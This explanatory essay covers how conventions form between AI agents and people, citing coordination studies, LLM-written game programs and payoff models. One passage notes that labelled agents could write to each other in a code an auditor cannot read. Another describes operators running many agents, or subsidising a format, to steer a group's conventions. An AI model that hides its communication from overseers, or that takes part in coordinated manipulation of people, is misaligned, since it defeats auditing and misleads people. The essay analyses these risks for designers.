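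Designers can also vary the training environment. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) found that self-play agents trained in many environments could cooperate with new partners, including people. But in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that such agents still formed private conventions in a game where two players must meet at the same goal. With new partners and new goal locations, these agents scored about half as much as agents trained with both varied environments and varied partners.

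Zhang and colleagues' agents also learned to predict what would happen next, which requires some idea of what the partner will do. When 73 people played Overcooked with six kinds of agent, they scored highest with Zhang and colleagues' agents and rated them the most adaptable. Those agents had never trained in the two kitchens used, while several of the other kinds had, including the one trained by Sarkar and colleagues' method.

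A designer also has to decide what counts as success. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who wants to make tomato soup even though onion soup takes fewer moves. An agent whose training partners all made onion soup kept adding onions, and the mixed soups were worthless. More partners would not have helped if they had all tried to maximise the same score. Agents trained to keep notes as short as possible could similarly ignore readers' preferences.

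### Telling agents the convention

Recent LLMs can learn a convention from a written description. Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents the rules of a game and asked them to write a program that would play well with unfamiliar partners. The agents could test their programs only against themselves, but programs from separate runs still worked well together, including those written by models from different companies. In the kitchen where self-play had scored 154 and −55, programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 138 with themselves and 137 with one another.

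For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues also supplied a beginner's guide to an online community's conventions. They tested the programs with a bot that follows those conventions and scores 21.1 when it plays with itself. The guide raised the score of Claude Fable 5.1's programs with this bot from 14.9 to 20.3, but slightly lowered their score with bots trained on records of human games, from 19.3 to 18.2. A written convention helps with partners who follow it but may not help with others.

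The instructions to cooperate with strangers were essential. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for the highest self-play score, more capable models produced programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores. So greater ability doesn't make an agent's conventions easier for strangers to follow unless the designer asks for that. None of the partners in these tests were people, so the results don't show how well people would do with the programs.

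### Group composition, labels and risk

A designer who wants plain notes in Game 2 would keep the number of agents below the dividing line of 14 or 16 out of 24, depending on when players revise. On a network, the designer would also give plain writers the best-connected positions. Prompts about whether to adopt a partner's phrasing look less useful, since they did not clearly improve agreement in Chen and colleagues' groups.

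Labels that identify AI agents are useful when people are in the minority and want to keep writing plainly to one another. Labels also let agents use code among themselves, so if an auditor has to read every note, the designer would need to add a rule about the format agents use with each other. Hiding which participants are AI agents would avoid this problem, but it would mislead people, who may also have a right to know.

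A designer could favour code in Game 1 by making players more willing to risk a worthless note, or favour plain writing by making them more cautious. The change has to reach enough of the group, since making only some agents bolder can split it. The designer would also have to test how an instruction such as "avoid the worst outcome" affects actual choices, because the theory's risk parameter can't be set directly in an LLM.

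### Who may choose

People with other aims can use the same methods. Suppose a company sells the only tool that reads a compressed format. It pays people to use the format until everyone does, then stops paying and starts charging 1.5 per note. Each player now gets 3.5, less than the 4 they got before the company arrived. Yet no one gains by being the only player to go back to plain writing, since that player would get only 3. The high price makes the convention fragile, because two players writing plainly by mistake are enough to give the others a reason to follow. A lower price would earn the company less per note but keep its customers for longer.

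Manipulators can also use committed agents, because one operator can run many of them. Guo and colleagues cite an estimate that machine accounts produce about 32% of posts on Twitter. Manipulation is easiest when people have little reason to care which convention they use, as in the naming game, where all names earn the same reward. Someone outside the group may still care a lot, for example because one of two product names advertises their company.

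Neither Guo and colleagues nor Song and colleagues include the designer's own interests in their models. Han and colleagues argue that models need to include the companies and interest groups that own agents, since those agents may act together. They also point out that transparency rules can change what people expect from AI systems and how they adapt to them. Requiring operators to disclose which agents they run would help people tell a widespread habit from a campaign, but it might not stop the campaign, because someone who knows why everyone else uses a format may still do best by using it.

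The survival of a convention after a subsidy ends is therefore no proof that people wanted it.

Adding up everyone's payoffs is one way to choose between conventions that different groups prefer. In Game 2, the total is higher under plain writing until agents outnumber humans two to one. With 15 agents and 9 humans, for example, plain writing gives a total of 42 and code gives 39. But adding up payoffs assumes that a unit of an operator's savings matters as much as a unit of a person's convenience. It also lets an operator gain influence by running more copies of the same agent. Giving each person and each operator one vote would prevent that, but would still leave out the auditor and anyone else who needs to read the notes.
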